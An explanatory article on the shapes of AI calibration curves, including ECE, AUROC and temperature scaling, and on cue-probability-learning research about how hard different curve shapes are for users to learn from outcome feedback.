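# The shapes of AI calibration curves and how hard they are for users to learn

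## What is a calibration curve, and what does a user have to learn from it?

Many AI systems give each answer a confidence score, a number that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. For example, an image classifier might label a photograph "cat" with a probability of 0.78, or a chatbot might say it is 90% sure of its answer to a history question. But a system can give a large batch of answers a score of 90% and get only 70% of them right. A calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram, plots the share of right answers at each score, with the score on the horizontal axis and the share on the vertical axis.

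A system is well calibrated when the two numbers agree. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, uses the familiar case of a weather forecast: if a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on roughly 70% of them. For a classifier, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{score} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

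On the plot, this is the diagonal.

### Where the scores come from

A classifier computes a probability for each possible label, and its confidence score is the highest of these. A language model's confidence score commonly comes from one of two sources. Token probability is the probability that the model's output layer assigns to the text of its answer, and stated confidence is the number the model writes when asked how confident it is. Token probabilities require access to the model's internals, which companies often don't provide, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues note in *Confidence Bench* (2026), while stated confidence requires only a prompt. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), for example, Zhao, He and colleagues have the model answer a question and then, in a second step, write a whole number from 0 to 99 as its confidence in that answer.

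Different ways of getting a confidence score from a model can give different results, even when both ask the model to state its confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked small language models for their confidence once as a number from 0 to 100 and once as a choice among five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". The rank correlation between the two was only 0.13. Speaking of "the" calibration curve of a model is therefore a little loose, because each curve also depends on how the score was obtained and which questions were asked.

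### Bins, and the average gap

Few answers in a finite set may have exactly the same score, so researchers group them into bins by score. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into M equal intervals. For each bin, they compute the average score and the accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. If accuracy is lower than the average score, the bin's point lies below the diagonal and the system is overconfident in that range. If accuracy is higher, the point lies above the diagonal and the system is underconfident. The same system can be overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others.

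The usual summary of the whole plot is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of answers, n_m is the number in bin m, and acc_m and conf_m are the accuracy and average score in that bin. ECE is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

Pavlovic works through a toy example with nine images and five bins. The two lowest bins are empty. The bin from 0.4 to 0.6 holds two answers with an average score of 0.545, and one is right, so the gap between average score and accuracy is 0.045. The next bin holds four answers averaging 0.6875, and three are right, a gap of 0.0625 toward underconfidence. The top bin holds three answers averaging 0.867, and two are right, a gap of 0.2. Weighting these gaps by 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 gives an ECE of about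 0.104. With ten bins, the same answers give about 0.18, if a score on the border goes into the lower bin. This case is extreme because there are only nine answers, but ECE is regularly criticized for being sensitive to the choice of bins.

A more serious limitation is that a classifier can have an excellent ECE even when its scores are useless. Pavlovic imagines a classifier that is shown ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and answers "cat" every time with a score of 0.7. Its ECE is zero, but because every score is the same, nobody could use the scores to find the three mistakes.

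This classifier lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. Someone draws one right and one wrong answer at random and bets that the right one has the higher score. The AUROC is how often they would win, so 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing the AUROC.

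The difference also appears in real measurements. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with a score based on how much ten sampled answers agreed. Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070. But it stayed close to the overall accuracy, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set it never went above 0.50 after calibration. The agreement score had twice the resolution, which measures how widely accuracy at different scores varies around the overall accuracy. This made it more useful for deciding which answers to keep, despite its worse ECE.

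Filtering answers by a well-calibrated score can still discard many right ones if the score discriminates weakly between right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71, about the average in the literature it reviews. In the simulation, a user who drops low-scoring answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also loses 52% of the right answers.

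### The user's side

People who use an AI system seldom see its calibration curve. They see an answer and a score, and sometimes they later learn whether the answer was right. Psychologists have studied tasks of this form since the 1950s. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) describes the typical experiment, in which a person tries over a series of trials to predict something, called the criterion, from one or more unreliable signals, called cues. Cue validity is the strength of the relation between a cue and the criterion, usually a correlation. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist in Manhattan who guesses the heights of skyscrapers from cues such as the number of floors, while a guide reveals the true height after each guess.

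For the user of an AI system, the confidence score is the cue, and whether the answer is right is the criterion. The user is worse off than the tourist in one respect, because the guide reveals the height the tourist was guessing, while the user can't learn the accuracy at a given score from a single answer. A wrong answer with a score of 80 is compatible with an accuracy of 80%, 60% or 30% at that score. The user can learn the height of the curve at 80 only from many answers with that score, which come one at a time and mixed in with all the others.

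This kind of learning relies on outcome feedback, in which the person finds out only what happened after each trial. Holzworth contrasts it with cognitive feedback, which is information about the person's own judgments or about how the task works. Showing the user a calibration curve would be cognitive feedback.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, recreated the user's situation in an experiment. On each of 50 trials, a participant saw an AI system's judgment about which color of dots was most numerous, along with a score to the nearest 10%. The participant said whether the judgment was correct or wrong and immediately learned the answer. Each color had the same number of dots, so only the score could help participants decide.

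To describe what a participant believes about the scores, Li and Steyvers use log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2, 99% has 4.6 and 99.9% has 6.9. The scale stretches out the region near certainty, so that the step from 90% to 99% is slightly longer than the step from 50% to 90%. This is reasonable, since the first of these steps cuts the errors to a tenth and the second only to a fifth. If c is the score and v is the accuracy that the person expects at that score, the model is

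$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The number b is a general level of trust, and w is how much the person's trust responds to the score. Someone who takes scores at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. Lowering b reduces trust at every score. If w = 0, the person ignores the scores, and if w is negative, they trust an answer less when its score is higher.

### Four systems with the same ECE

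Suppose four AI systems each give the scores 60, 70, 80 and 90 equally often. The table lists the percentage of the time each system is right at each score.

| Curve | At 60 | At 70 | At 80 | At 90 | Cue validity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Flat | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Falling | 60 | 58 | 54 | 48 | −0.09 | 0.45 |
| Turning back | 50 | 65 | 60 | 45 | −0.04 | 0.47 |

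All four are right 55% of the time and have an ECE of 0.20. Accuracy never exceeds the score in any of them, so the average gap is the average score of 75% minus the overall accuracy of 55%.

A user who knew both curves would treat the two systems differently. With the rising system, the user would subtract 20 points from every score, and a higher score would still mean that an answer is more likely to be right. To accept only answers that are more likely right than wrong, the user would accept those scored 80 or 90 and refuse those scored 60, while 70 would be a toss-up. With the flat system, the user would ignore the score, treat every answer as having a 55% chance of being right, and look elsewhere for signs of error.

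The user should read the falling system's scores backwards, since a 60 deserves the most trust and a 90 is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. With the system that turns back, the user has to find out where accuracy peaks, because neither subtracting from the scores nor reversing them will work. The user should accept answers at 70 and 80, refuse them at 90, and treat a 60 as a 50–50 chance.

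In the log-odds formula, values of about −0.7 for b and 0.7 for w reproduce the rising curve to within about three percentage points. A person who starts by taking scores at face value only has to lower b and reduce w slightly to learn it. They would have to reduce w to zero for the flat curve, and make it negative, about −0.3, for the falling curve. No values of b and w produce the last curve, because the formula's curve can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay level. A person whose beliefs followed this formula could therefore never learn the last curve, however many answers they checked.

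Measures of discrimination, such as AUROC and cue validity, also don't show how much a user can gain from learning a curve. The system that turns back looks almost like the flat one on both measures, because they pick up an overall upward or downward trend and a peak in the middle largely cancels out. But its scores are more useful than those of the falling system. A user who takes all the scores at face value accepts everything and is right in 55 cases out of 100 with any of the four systems. Following the best rule raises that to 60 with the rising system, 57.5 with the one that turns back and 56 with the falling one, while the flat system offers no gain. Some curves are therefore hard to learn and improve the user's decisions only slightly once learned.

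A curve further from the diagonal can be easier to learn than one closer to it. Take a fifth system that is right 20, 30, 40 and 50% of the time at the same four scores. Its ECE is 0.40, twice that of the other four, but the rule is still a plain discount, now of 40 points, though a user may take longer to learn one so large. A sixth system that is right 74, 76, 77 and 73% of the time has an ECE of only 0.10, but its curve rises and then falls. Experiments on learning from a single cue give some reason to expect that shape will matter. *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs by Humans*, a review by Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues, reports that people learn rising relations faster than falling ones and have even more trouble with relations that change direction.

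For simplicity, the example made the four scores equally common. In practice, a user encounters both the curve's shape and the score distribution, which is how often the system gives each score. Guo and colleagues point out that a reliability diagram doesn't show this distribution, so a bin with five answers can look just like a bin with five thousand. Real distributions vary a good deal, and many are concentrated at high scores. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence spread over the full range, while almost all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores were either near 25% or between 80 and 100%. *CALIBER* (2026) leaves one method off its reliability diagrams because that method's scores fell in only one or two bins, too few to draw a curve.

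Suppose the rising system gives 94 of every 100 answers a score of 90, and splits the other six evenly among scores of 60, 70 and 80. Its curve is unchanged, and its ECE is still 0.20. But a user who checks 100 answers now sees only two with a score of 60, and both may well be right.

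## Which relations between a cue and an outcome are hardest to learn?

People are slowest to learn a relation when the outcome rises and falls repeatedly as the cue increases, and fastest when the relation is a straight, rising line. Busemeyer and colleagues drew this conclusion from about thirty years of experiments with a single cue, and ranked five kinds of relation by difficulty. The table gives their ranking, hardest first, with the calibration curve that would match each relation.

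| Relation | Matching calibration curve |
|---|---|
| Cyclic | Accuracy rises and falls at least twice as the score increases |
| Non-monotonic | Accuracy rises and then falls, or falls and then rises |
| Falling | Higher scores always go with lower accuracy |
| Rising but curved | Accuracy always rises with the score, but faster in some ranges than in others |
| Rising and straight | Each extra point of score adds the same amount of accuracy |

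Busemeyer and colleagues call this order tentative. Several research groups had confirmed most of its steps, but only one experiment, by Byun (1995), supported ranking cyclic relations as the hardest. In that experiment, participants had much more trouble learning a sine wave than a quadratic relation, which changes direction only once.

### How the experiments work

Training usually lasts several hundred trials, with outcome feedback after each one. DeLosh and colleagues, for example, showed the cue as a bar. The participant drew a second bar as a prediction, and a third bar then showed the correct length. Koh and Meyer (1991) played tones of different durations, and participants learned how far to move for each one. Other researchers used numbers.

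The cue may determine the outcome exactly, or the experimenter may add random error, so that even someone who knows the relation perfectly can't predict every outcome. Researchers measure learning by the average distance between predictions and true values, or by the correlation between them. Many experiments present several cues at once. These are relevant too, because an AI user can consider the answer itself and their own knowledge as well as the confidence score.

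Carroll (1963) found that people learn a smooth relation more easily than a random one, even if the smooth relation changes direction. Participants saw a mark at one of 15 positions along a narrow rectangle and learned where to put a second mark on a line below it. For some, the two positions followed a straight line or a quadratic curve. For others, Carroll paired the same positions at random. Busemeyer and colleagues report that the average error during training was 0.03 for the straight line and 0.94 for its shuffled version, and 0.58 for the quadratic curve and 1.29 for its shuffled version. People seem to use what they learn about one cue value to predict the outcome at nearby values, which works only if the relation is smooth.

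### Rising relations, straight and curved

Byun compared five relations that always rise. The straight line was the easiest to learn and an S-shaped curve was the hardest. The second hardest was a logarithmic curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, and two gentler curves ranked between it and the straight line. Participants' predictions were closer to a straight line than the true curve was, so they were too low where the curve lay above the line and too high where it lay below.

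If an AI system's accuracy hardly changed between scores of 50 and 90 and then climbed steeply, a user who made the same error as Byun's participants would overestimate the accuracy of answers scored 70 or 80. They would still be right that higher-scored answers are more accurate, so the error would mainly affect decisions in the middle of the range.

With enough practice, people can learn a curved relation. Summers, Summers and Karkau (1969) had students predict the age of simulated blood cells from two features of each cell, over 640 trials. According to the abstract in Holzworth's bibliography, students first treated the relation as a straight line, but their predictions generally came to match the one they were given, whether it was linear, multiplicative or exponential.

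### Falling relations

Björkman (1965) gave twelve-year-olds a paper-and-pencil test with pairs of lines. In one group, longer cue lines went with longer answer lines, and in the other, longer cue lines went with shorter answer lines. The children given the positive relation learned better and did better on new line lengths. Brehmer (1973) tested 96 high school students and likewise found that people learn positive relations faster than negative ones.

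Naylor and Clark (1968) varied the strength of the relation as well as its direction. Nine groups of ten undergraduates each completed 200 trials, and the correlation between cue and criterion ranged from −0.8 to +0.8 across the groups. Holzworth reports that the students' predictions followed the cue more closely than the criterion did when the correlation was positive, and less closely when it was negative.

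In *Positive and negative cue redundancy in multiple cue probability learning* (Schmitt and Dudycha, 1975), students with negative cues learned almost nothing. The 80 psychology students predicted a number from two other numbers over 150 trials. On each trial, they had about 15 seconds to estimate the number and then saw the correct answer for about 10 seconds. The two cues had validities (correlations with the outcome) of 0.60 and 0.20 for half of the students, and −0.60 and −0.20 for the other half. With both positive and negative cues, the best combination of the two accounted for 90% of the variation in the outcome in one experiment and 70% in the other.

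In the first of these experiments, students with positive cues were already ahead after 25 trials and kept improving, while students with negative cues showed no significant improvement. In the second, neither group improved significantly, but students with positive cues again did much better overall. Much of their advantage may therefore have come from students assuming at the start that a higher cue means a higher criterion, which would let those with positive cues do fairly well before they had learned anything.

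Not every experiment found such a large difference. Eisler and Spolander (1970) taught straight-line relations to three groups of only seven sixth graders each, and the group with the falling relation did about as well as the two with rising ones. Slovic (1974) ran two larger experiments, with 83 and 54 undergraduates, and found that the similarity between cue and criterion mattered most. Slovic also found that a falling relation became much easier to learn without the trials that paired a middling cue with a middling criterion. This is probably because these trials fit a rising line as well as a falling one, so they don't help the learner work out which is right.

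The spread of the cue values matters for a similar reason. In three experiments with 180 undergraduates, Naylor and Domine (1981) found that people tended to learn a relation fastest when the cue values clustered around two separate points, more slowly when the values were evenly spread, and slowest when they clustered around the middle. A user would therefore probably notice a falling calibration curve sooner if the AI system gave both low and high scores than if almost all its scores were between 90 and 100, because the user would then have little to compare.

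Telling people about the relation removes much of the difficulty. Sniezek, Dudycha and Schmitt (1978), in *Learning of Negative Cue Validities as a Function of Statistical Sophistication*, gave 60 students two cues with negative validity. Students with more mathematical training learned faster. Performance also improved greatly as the instructions about negative relations became more detailed, and students given thorough instructions could use a negative rule immediately. This suggests that people in the other experiments had more trouble discovering that the relation was negative than using it.

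*The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) gives more evidence that the useful thing to know about a cue is its direction, meaning which outcome it points to. Its three experiments used cues that were categories instead of quantities. Earlier research had found that, in such tasks, feedback beyond the outcomes often failed to help or even made people worse. Here, feedback helped when it let people work out a cue's direction. But people then seem to have used the cues linearly, even though the true relation was nonlinear.

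Telling users that "this system is more often wrong when it is very confident" might help them learn a falling calibration curve in far fewer trials, but a curve that both rises and falls has no single direction to describe.

### Relations that turn back

Sheets and Miller (1974) gave 80 undergraduates tasks with several cues. Each cue's relation to the outcome was a rising line, a falling line, a U or an upside-down U. The students learned the two straight relations better than the two curved ones. From the pattern of errors, Sheets and Miller concluded that people first look for a straight, rising relation and only later for curved ones.

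De Klerk and Oppe (1972) found a similar sequence with a single cue. Their 16 participants, who were learning a quadratic relation, first improved the straight-line part of their predictions and then the curved part. If an AI system's accuracy peaks at medium scores, the best straight line through its calibration curve can be almost flat, as it is for the earlier example system whose curve turns back. A user who looks for a straight line first would find almost no trend, and might give up on the scores before learning the curved part.

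A relation is easier to learn when it goes mostly in one direction. De Klerk and Vroon (1974) compared three curves in groups of eight people and found that the U was hardest to learn, followed by a reversed J and then a J. A calibration curve that rises over most of its range and bends down only at the end may therefore be easier to learn than one with a peak in the middle, although this experiment didn't test that exact shape.

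Researchers disagree about whether people can learn nonlinear relations from outcomes alone. Hammond and Summers (1965) gave 30 people one cue with a linear relation to the outcome and one with a nonlinear relation. Participants got better at using the nonlinear cue, and their performance depended on what the instructions told them about the task. But in an experiment by Brehmer (1987), described in Holzworth's bibliography, 32 undergraduates quickly learned tasks with linear relations and didn't learn the nonlinear ones at all.

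Hoffman, Earle and Slovic (1981) got the same negative result with three nonlinear cues, even when participants could choose the cue values themselves. But participants did learn when a computer display showed them the characteristics of both the task and their own responses. This suggests that they were able to learn the relation, but that seeing outcomes one at a time was a poor way to learn it.

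Understanding a relation and applying it accurately are also separate skills. Deane, Hammond and Summers (1972) measured each skill in two experiments with 100 undergraduates, and argued that the difference between them helps explain why people do so badly on nonlinear tasks. Brehmer (1971) tested only application, by giving people a rule for assigning numbers to lines. They were most skilled at applying rising linear rules, then falling linear rules, and least skilled with U-shaped ones. Application may be easier for AI users, because they seldom need to estimate an answer's accuracy as a number, and remembering "trust it between 70 and 80" is simpler than tracing a curve.

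People also rely less on a nonlinear cue when they have simpler ones. Brehmer (1973) gave 48 pairs of students one linear and one nonlinear cue. The students gave less weight to the nonlinear cue, and even less when they used it together with the linear one. An AI user may have simpler cues, such as how familiar an answer sounds, and may neglect a confidence score that has a complicated relation to accuracy.

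### Expectations and labels

In almost all of these experiments, people start by expecting a straight line. Busemeyer and colleagues report that when people learn a nonlinear relation with a neutral cover story, a straight line fits their early predictions best. As training continues, the true curve gradually comes to fit their predictions better than the line does. People also expect the outcome to increase with the cue unless the story suggests otherwise.

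Labels can strengthen or weaken people's expectation that an outcome rises with a cue. People asked to predict the quality of goods from their price expect quality to rise with price. If it falls instead, they learn this gradually, and more slowly than they would with labels that suggested the right direction. Muchinsky and Dudycha (1975) asked 160 undergraduates to predict a loan applicant's credit score from monthly debt and number of creditors. Students did about equally well with positive and negative cues when the cues had these labels, but did better with positive cues when the labels were abstract, such as "Cue 1".

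False labels can also mislead people who have been told how strongly each cue relates to the outcome. Miller (1971) had more than 400 people predict students' examination results from three cues and told them the exact correlation of each cue with the results. Except for 49 statisticians, they still did worse when false labels conflicted with those correlations.

People may learn a relation better with misleading labels than with abstract ones. Sniezek (1986) found that people with a single cue learned most about its relation to the outcome when the labels suggested the true direction. But they also learned more with labels that suggested the wrong direction, or no direction, than with abstract labels. One explanation Sniezek offers is that people remember past trials more easily when the variables mean something.

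The label "confidence" strongly suggests that higher scores mean more reliable answers, which users would probably have expected anyway. This helps them learn any rising curve, even one far below the diagonal, but both the label and the expectation are wrong when the curve falls.

Experiments with random outcomes suggest that a flat calibration curve, which isn't part of the ranking, may be hard to recognize. In two experiments with 64 undergraduates, Alm and Brehmer (1980) found that many couldn't learn that a random task was random. In a later experiment with 48 undergraduates (Alm and Brehmer, 1982), people behaved in about the same way whether the cue was useless or had a validity of 0.40. Alm and Brehmer suspected that people learn nothing in tasks with such weak cues, and only appear to because they use a linear rule whatever the task. A user could likewise keep trusting high scores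 more than low ones when the scores carry no information.

### Scores that seldom or never come up

Once people have been trained, researchers often test them on new cue values without telling them the outcomes. Busemeyer and colleagues report that when the new values fall between those used in training (interpolation), people are almost as accurate as they are on the values they practised, whether the relation is straight, curved or quadratic. A user who has learned how reliable a system is at confidence levels of 70 and 80 can probably make a good guess about 75.

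People are less accurate when they extrapolate beyond the range of values they trained on. They get the direction of the relation right but misjudge how much the outcome changes. Someone who has seen only scores above 80 would have to extrapolate to judge an answer scored 50. Extrapolating is especially risky if the curve changes direction outside the familiar range, because nothing in the user's experience would suggest the change.

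The order of trials also matters for the harder relations. Byun and DeLosh each showed some participants the cue values from lowest to highest and others the same values in random order. The order made no difference for a rising straight line, but going from low to high helped people learn quadratic and cyclic relations. In ordinary use, an AI system's scores don't arrive from lowest to highest, so users with a complicated curve to learn don't get this help.

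### Do people test rules or adjust associations?

Brehmer (1974) proposed that people learn these relations by testing hypotheses. In this account, a learner has a stock of possible rules and tries them one at a time, dropping any that don't seem to work. Some rules come to mind more easily than others: a rising straight line comes first, then a falling line, then the U-shaped rules. A relation is hard to learn when its rule comes late in this order.

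Brehmer tested this account in five experiments with 140 students. The first three measured how readily people thought of each rule, by asking them to estimate and produce relations. In the fourth, the speed at which people learned each relation agreed with these measurements. In the fifth, people said which rule they were trying, and they went through the rules in the predicted order.

Later results fit the theory less well, according to the abstracts in Holzworth's bibliography. Brehmer (1975) found that people could learn J-shaped relations, which weren't among the four rules. They either had more rules than Brehmer had thought or could construct new ones. Brehmer, Alm and Warg (1985) measured which rules people had available before training. They found that having the right rule was neither necessary nor sufficient for learning the relation, though they thought their measurements might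 be too unreliable to predict what individuals would do.

Busemeyer and colleagues object that Brehmer never specified how learners decide to reject a rule, or how they choose its slope and height. They prefer an associative network, adapted from models of how people learn categories. It has a row of input units, each standing for a possible cue value, and a row of output units, each standing for a possible criterion value. A cue x activates the input unit for that value most strongly, and its neighbors less:

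$$a_i(x) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{X_i - x}{\sigma}\right)^2\right]$$

Here X_i is the value that input unit i stands for, and σ sets how far the activation spreads. Each input unit i has a connection of strength k_ij to each output unit j, and the activation of an output unit is the sum of what it receives:

$$o_j(x) = \sum_i k_{ij}\,a_i(x)$$

The network's average prediction is the average of the criterion values, weighted by the activation of their output units. After the true criterion z appears, every connection changes a little:

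$$k_{ij} \leftarrow k_{ij} + \alpha\,a_i(x)\,\bigl[t_j(z) - o_j(x)\bigr]$$

The term t_j(z) is the activation that output unit j should have had, given the true criterion, so the expression in brackets is the error. Connections to an output unit become weaker if it was too active and stronger if it wasn't active enough. The learning rate α scales the change. Only connections from active input units change much, so each trial mainly affects the network's response to the cue just presented and to similar cues.

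In their simulations, Busemeyer and colleagues set α to 0.07 and σ to 5% of the range of cue values, with input units 1% apart. With these settings, one trial removes about 44% of the error at the cue value shown. It also shifts the output by about 27% of that error for a cue 5% of the range away, by about 6% for a cue 10% away, and by almost nothing for a cue 20% away.

This spreading explains why the network learns smooth relations faster than random pairings. What it learns about one cue is useful for nearby cues if their outcomes are similar, but usually wrong for them if the pairings are random. The spreading also produces the flattened bends that Byun saw in people, because the network's output at a bend mixes in what it has learned on either side.

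Spreading alone doesn't explain why falling relations are harder, because a network that starts with no useful connections learns rising and falling lines equally fast. To reproduce the human results, Busemeyer and colleagues gave the network connections that already encoded a rising line, which it had to undo before it could learn a falling one. To get the order of Byun's five rising curves right, the researchers had to choose the starting line more carefully, so that it ran from the lowest cue and criterion values to the highest.

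Both explanations therefore assume, without really explaining why, that people start with a rising straight line. Brehmer makes it the first rule that people try, and Busemeyer and colleagues build it into the connections. The explanations differ on what happens next. If people test rules, a run of confident mistakes by an AI might lead a user to drop the rule "higher is better" at every score at once. If people adjust associations, the same mistakes would lower the user's trust in high scores and leave their trust in low scores almost unchanged.

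People's descriptions of what they are doing support rule testing. The benefit of seeing cues in order is weaker evidence for it, because order makes a rule easier to check but also helps the network. When Busemeyer and colleagues trained the network on cues in order instead of at random, its average error fell from 0.033 to 0.028 for a falling line and from 0.044 to 0.031 for a quadratic curve.

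Neither the basic network nor models that fit a polynomial extrapolate the way people do. Outside its training range, the basic network returns to the line it started with, whereas people continue the trend they have learned. After training on a curve that rises and levels off, polynomial models can turn downward beyond the familiar range, while people's predictions keep rising. A combined model matched human behavior best. It uses the network to produce outputs for familiar cues and a rule that extends a straight line from the nearest ones.

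This combination seems the more useful of the two for thinking about AI users, because it specifies what happens on each trial and at scores the user hasn't seen. But it models average behavior, and some users may well test explicit rules, especially if they know what a calibration curve is.

### From graded outcomes to right and wrong answers

In most of these experiments, the outcome was a quantity, such as a length or a number, so participants got more information from each trial than an AI user gets from seeing whether an answer was right. Cue validities show how large this difference can be. At a validity of 0.8, the strongest in Naylor and Clark's experiment, the cue accounts for 64% of the variation in outcomes. The example AI system whose accuracy rises from 40% to 70% has a validity of 0.22, so its scores account for about 5%. Alm and Brehmer's participants behaved as if even a cue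 with a validity of 0.40 were random. The easiest relation in the ranking may therefore be hard to learn when the outcomes are only right or wrong.

The network's settings don't transfer directly either. Suppose it has only two output units, for "right" and "wrong", and predicts that answers scored 80 will be right 80% of the time. With the settings above, a single wrong answer at 80 would lower that prediction to about 45%. The network would need a much lower learning rate to learn from such noisy outcomes, so it would take many more trials to move away from its starting line.

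The ranking is less certain when the outcome is a category. Waldmann, Holyoak and Fratianne (1995), in *Causal Models and the Acquisition of Category Structure*, describe the evidence on how people learn categories as mixed. They cite an experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) that used objects with three features. People found it easier to learn a nonlinear rule, which depended on whether exactly one of two features was present, than a linear rule that required at least two of the three. The linear rule may have been harder because it involved more features.

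Knowing the reason for a pattern can also make it easier to learn. Waldmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Wattenmaker and colleagues (1986), in which people learned to tell house painters from construction workers. A linear rule was easier to learn at first, but the nonlinear rule became easier once people were given the hint that some painters work indoors and others outdoors. The hint helped because it made sense that indoor painters work all year and outdoor painters stop in winter. These tasks combined several features, so they provide little direct evidence about the shape of a single curve, but a user who knew why an AI system fails at its highest scores might find that pattern easier to learn.

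Whether a relation counts as straight depends on the scale. Koh and Meyer found an advantage for straight lines only when they measured tones and movements on a logarithmic scale. The scale matters for confidence scores too. Suppose the log-odds of a system's accuracy are always half the log-odds of its score, so that a score of 90% means an accuracy of 75% and a score of 99% means 91%. This curve is straight in log-odds but bends in percentages, where accuracy rises 25 points as the score goes from 50 to 90 and another 16 points as it goes from 90 to 99. A constant discount of 20 points is straight in percentages but bends in log-odds. Which of the two curves is easier to learn depends on how people perceive the scores.

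This affects only the boundary between straight and curved relations. Stretching a scale can't turn a rising curve into a falling one or remove a peak, so the higher places in the ranking are the same in percentages and log-odds.

How a system displays its scores may also matter. In *An investigation of the role of some person and situation variables* (2017), people learned to use several cues more easily when they saw the cues and feedback as graphics instead of numbers. People with more working memory learned better and benefited most from the graphics. Since most earlier experiments used numbers, the paper concludes that researchers should re-evaluate those findings. Users might learn the same calibration curve at different speeds depending on whether an AI system shows its confidence as a bar or a percentage.

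## What shapes do the curves of deep classifiers take?

Deep classifiers are many-layered neural networks that sort images or documents into categories. Their calibration curves usually rise with the score but are seldom straight. An overconfident network's curve tends to climb slowly through the middle scores and steeply near 100%, while an underconfident network's curve tends to climb early and then level off. Researchers have measured both kinds, and a change of data can alter either one substantially.

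### From LeNet to ResNet

In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems and found that the curves of neural networks followed the diagonal closely. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the curves of newer, more accurate networks no longer did.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016. Both classified images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small color photographs in 100 categories. LeNet's scores ranged widely, their average was close to its accuracy, and its curve ran near the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.049. The ResNet got more images right, but its scores clustered near 1 and its curve fell well below the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.165.

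Deep classifiers may become overconfident because of how they are trained. Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right label. Once the network labels nearly every training image correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of a right label from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the answer. The extra confidence does harm on new images, where some answers are wrong. Guo and colleagues saw this in a ResNet variant. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss rose because its probabilities got worse.

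ECE grew when Guo and colleagues added layers to a network or widened them, perhaps because bigger networks can fit the training images more completely. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large connection strengths, kept improving calibration well past the point of best accuracy, but designers had been using less and less of it. Guo and colleagues report that these factors are associated with overconfidence but don't claim to have shown that any of them causes it.

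### Temperature scaling and the bend in the curve

Guo and colleagues also found a very simple correction, and its success says a good deal about the shape of the curves. A classifier first computes a number for each label k, the logit z_k. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. (Language models compute their token probabilities in the same way.) Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before this step:

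$$q = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here q is the corrected score. A temperature T above 1 lowers the scores, a temperature below 1 raises them, and T = 1 leaves them unchanged. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest loss on examples the network hasn't trained on. The label with the highest logit stays the same, so the system's answers don't change.

For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, this one number cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. Guo and colleagues also tried fitting a separate multiplier for each category, but the multipliers came out nearly the same, so most of the miscalibration was overconfidence that was uniform across categories.

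With only two labels, the log-odds of the score p is the difference between the two logits. Dividing both logits by T therefore divides the log-odds by T:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the correction works perfectly, q is the accuracy of answers that originally had the score p, so this equation is also the calibration curve of the uncorrected network. In log-odds, the curve is a straight line with slope 1/T that passes through the 50% point. This is Li and Steyvers's formula for a user's beliefs with b = 0 and w = 1/T, so a person whose beliefs follow that formula could in principle learn the curve exactly.

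The line becomes a curve when plotted in percentages. The table shows the accuracy at each score, in percent, for an overconfident network that needs a temperature of 2 and an underconfident one that needs a temperature of 0.5.

| Score | Accuracy if T = 2 | Accuracy if T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 55 | 69 |
| 70 | 60 | 84 |
| 80 | 67 | 94 |
| 90 | 75 | 99 |
| 99 | 91 | 99.99 |
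| 99.9 | 97 | 99.9999 |

A temperature of 2 gives the curve from the earlier example, in which the log-odds of the accuracy were half those of the score. The true odds are the square root of the stated odds, so a score of 90 (odds of 9 to 1) corresponds to an accuracy of 75% (3 to 1). One more point of score adds about half a point of accuracy near 50, one point near 90 and four points near 99. The gap between score and accuracy is widest near 90, at 15 points, so subtracting the same number of points from every score would not correct them.

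The underconfident network's curve bends the opposite way. Its accuracy rises 44 points between scores of 50 and 80, and less than 6 points after that. Both relations are rising and curved, which is the second-easiest kind to learn of the five that Busemeyer and colleagues ranked.

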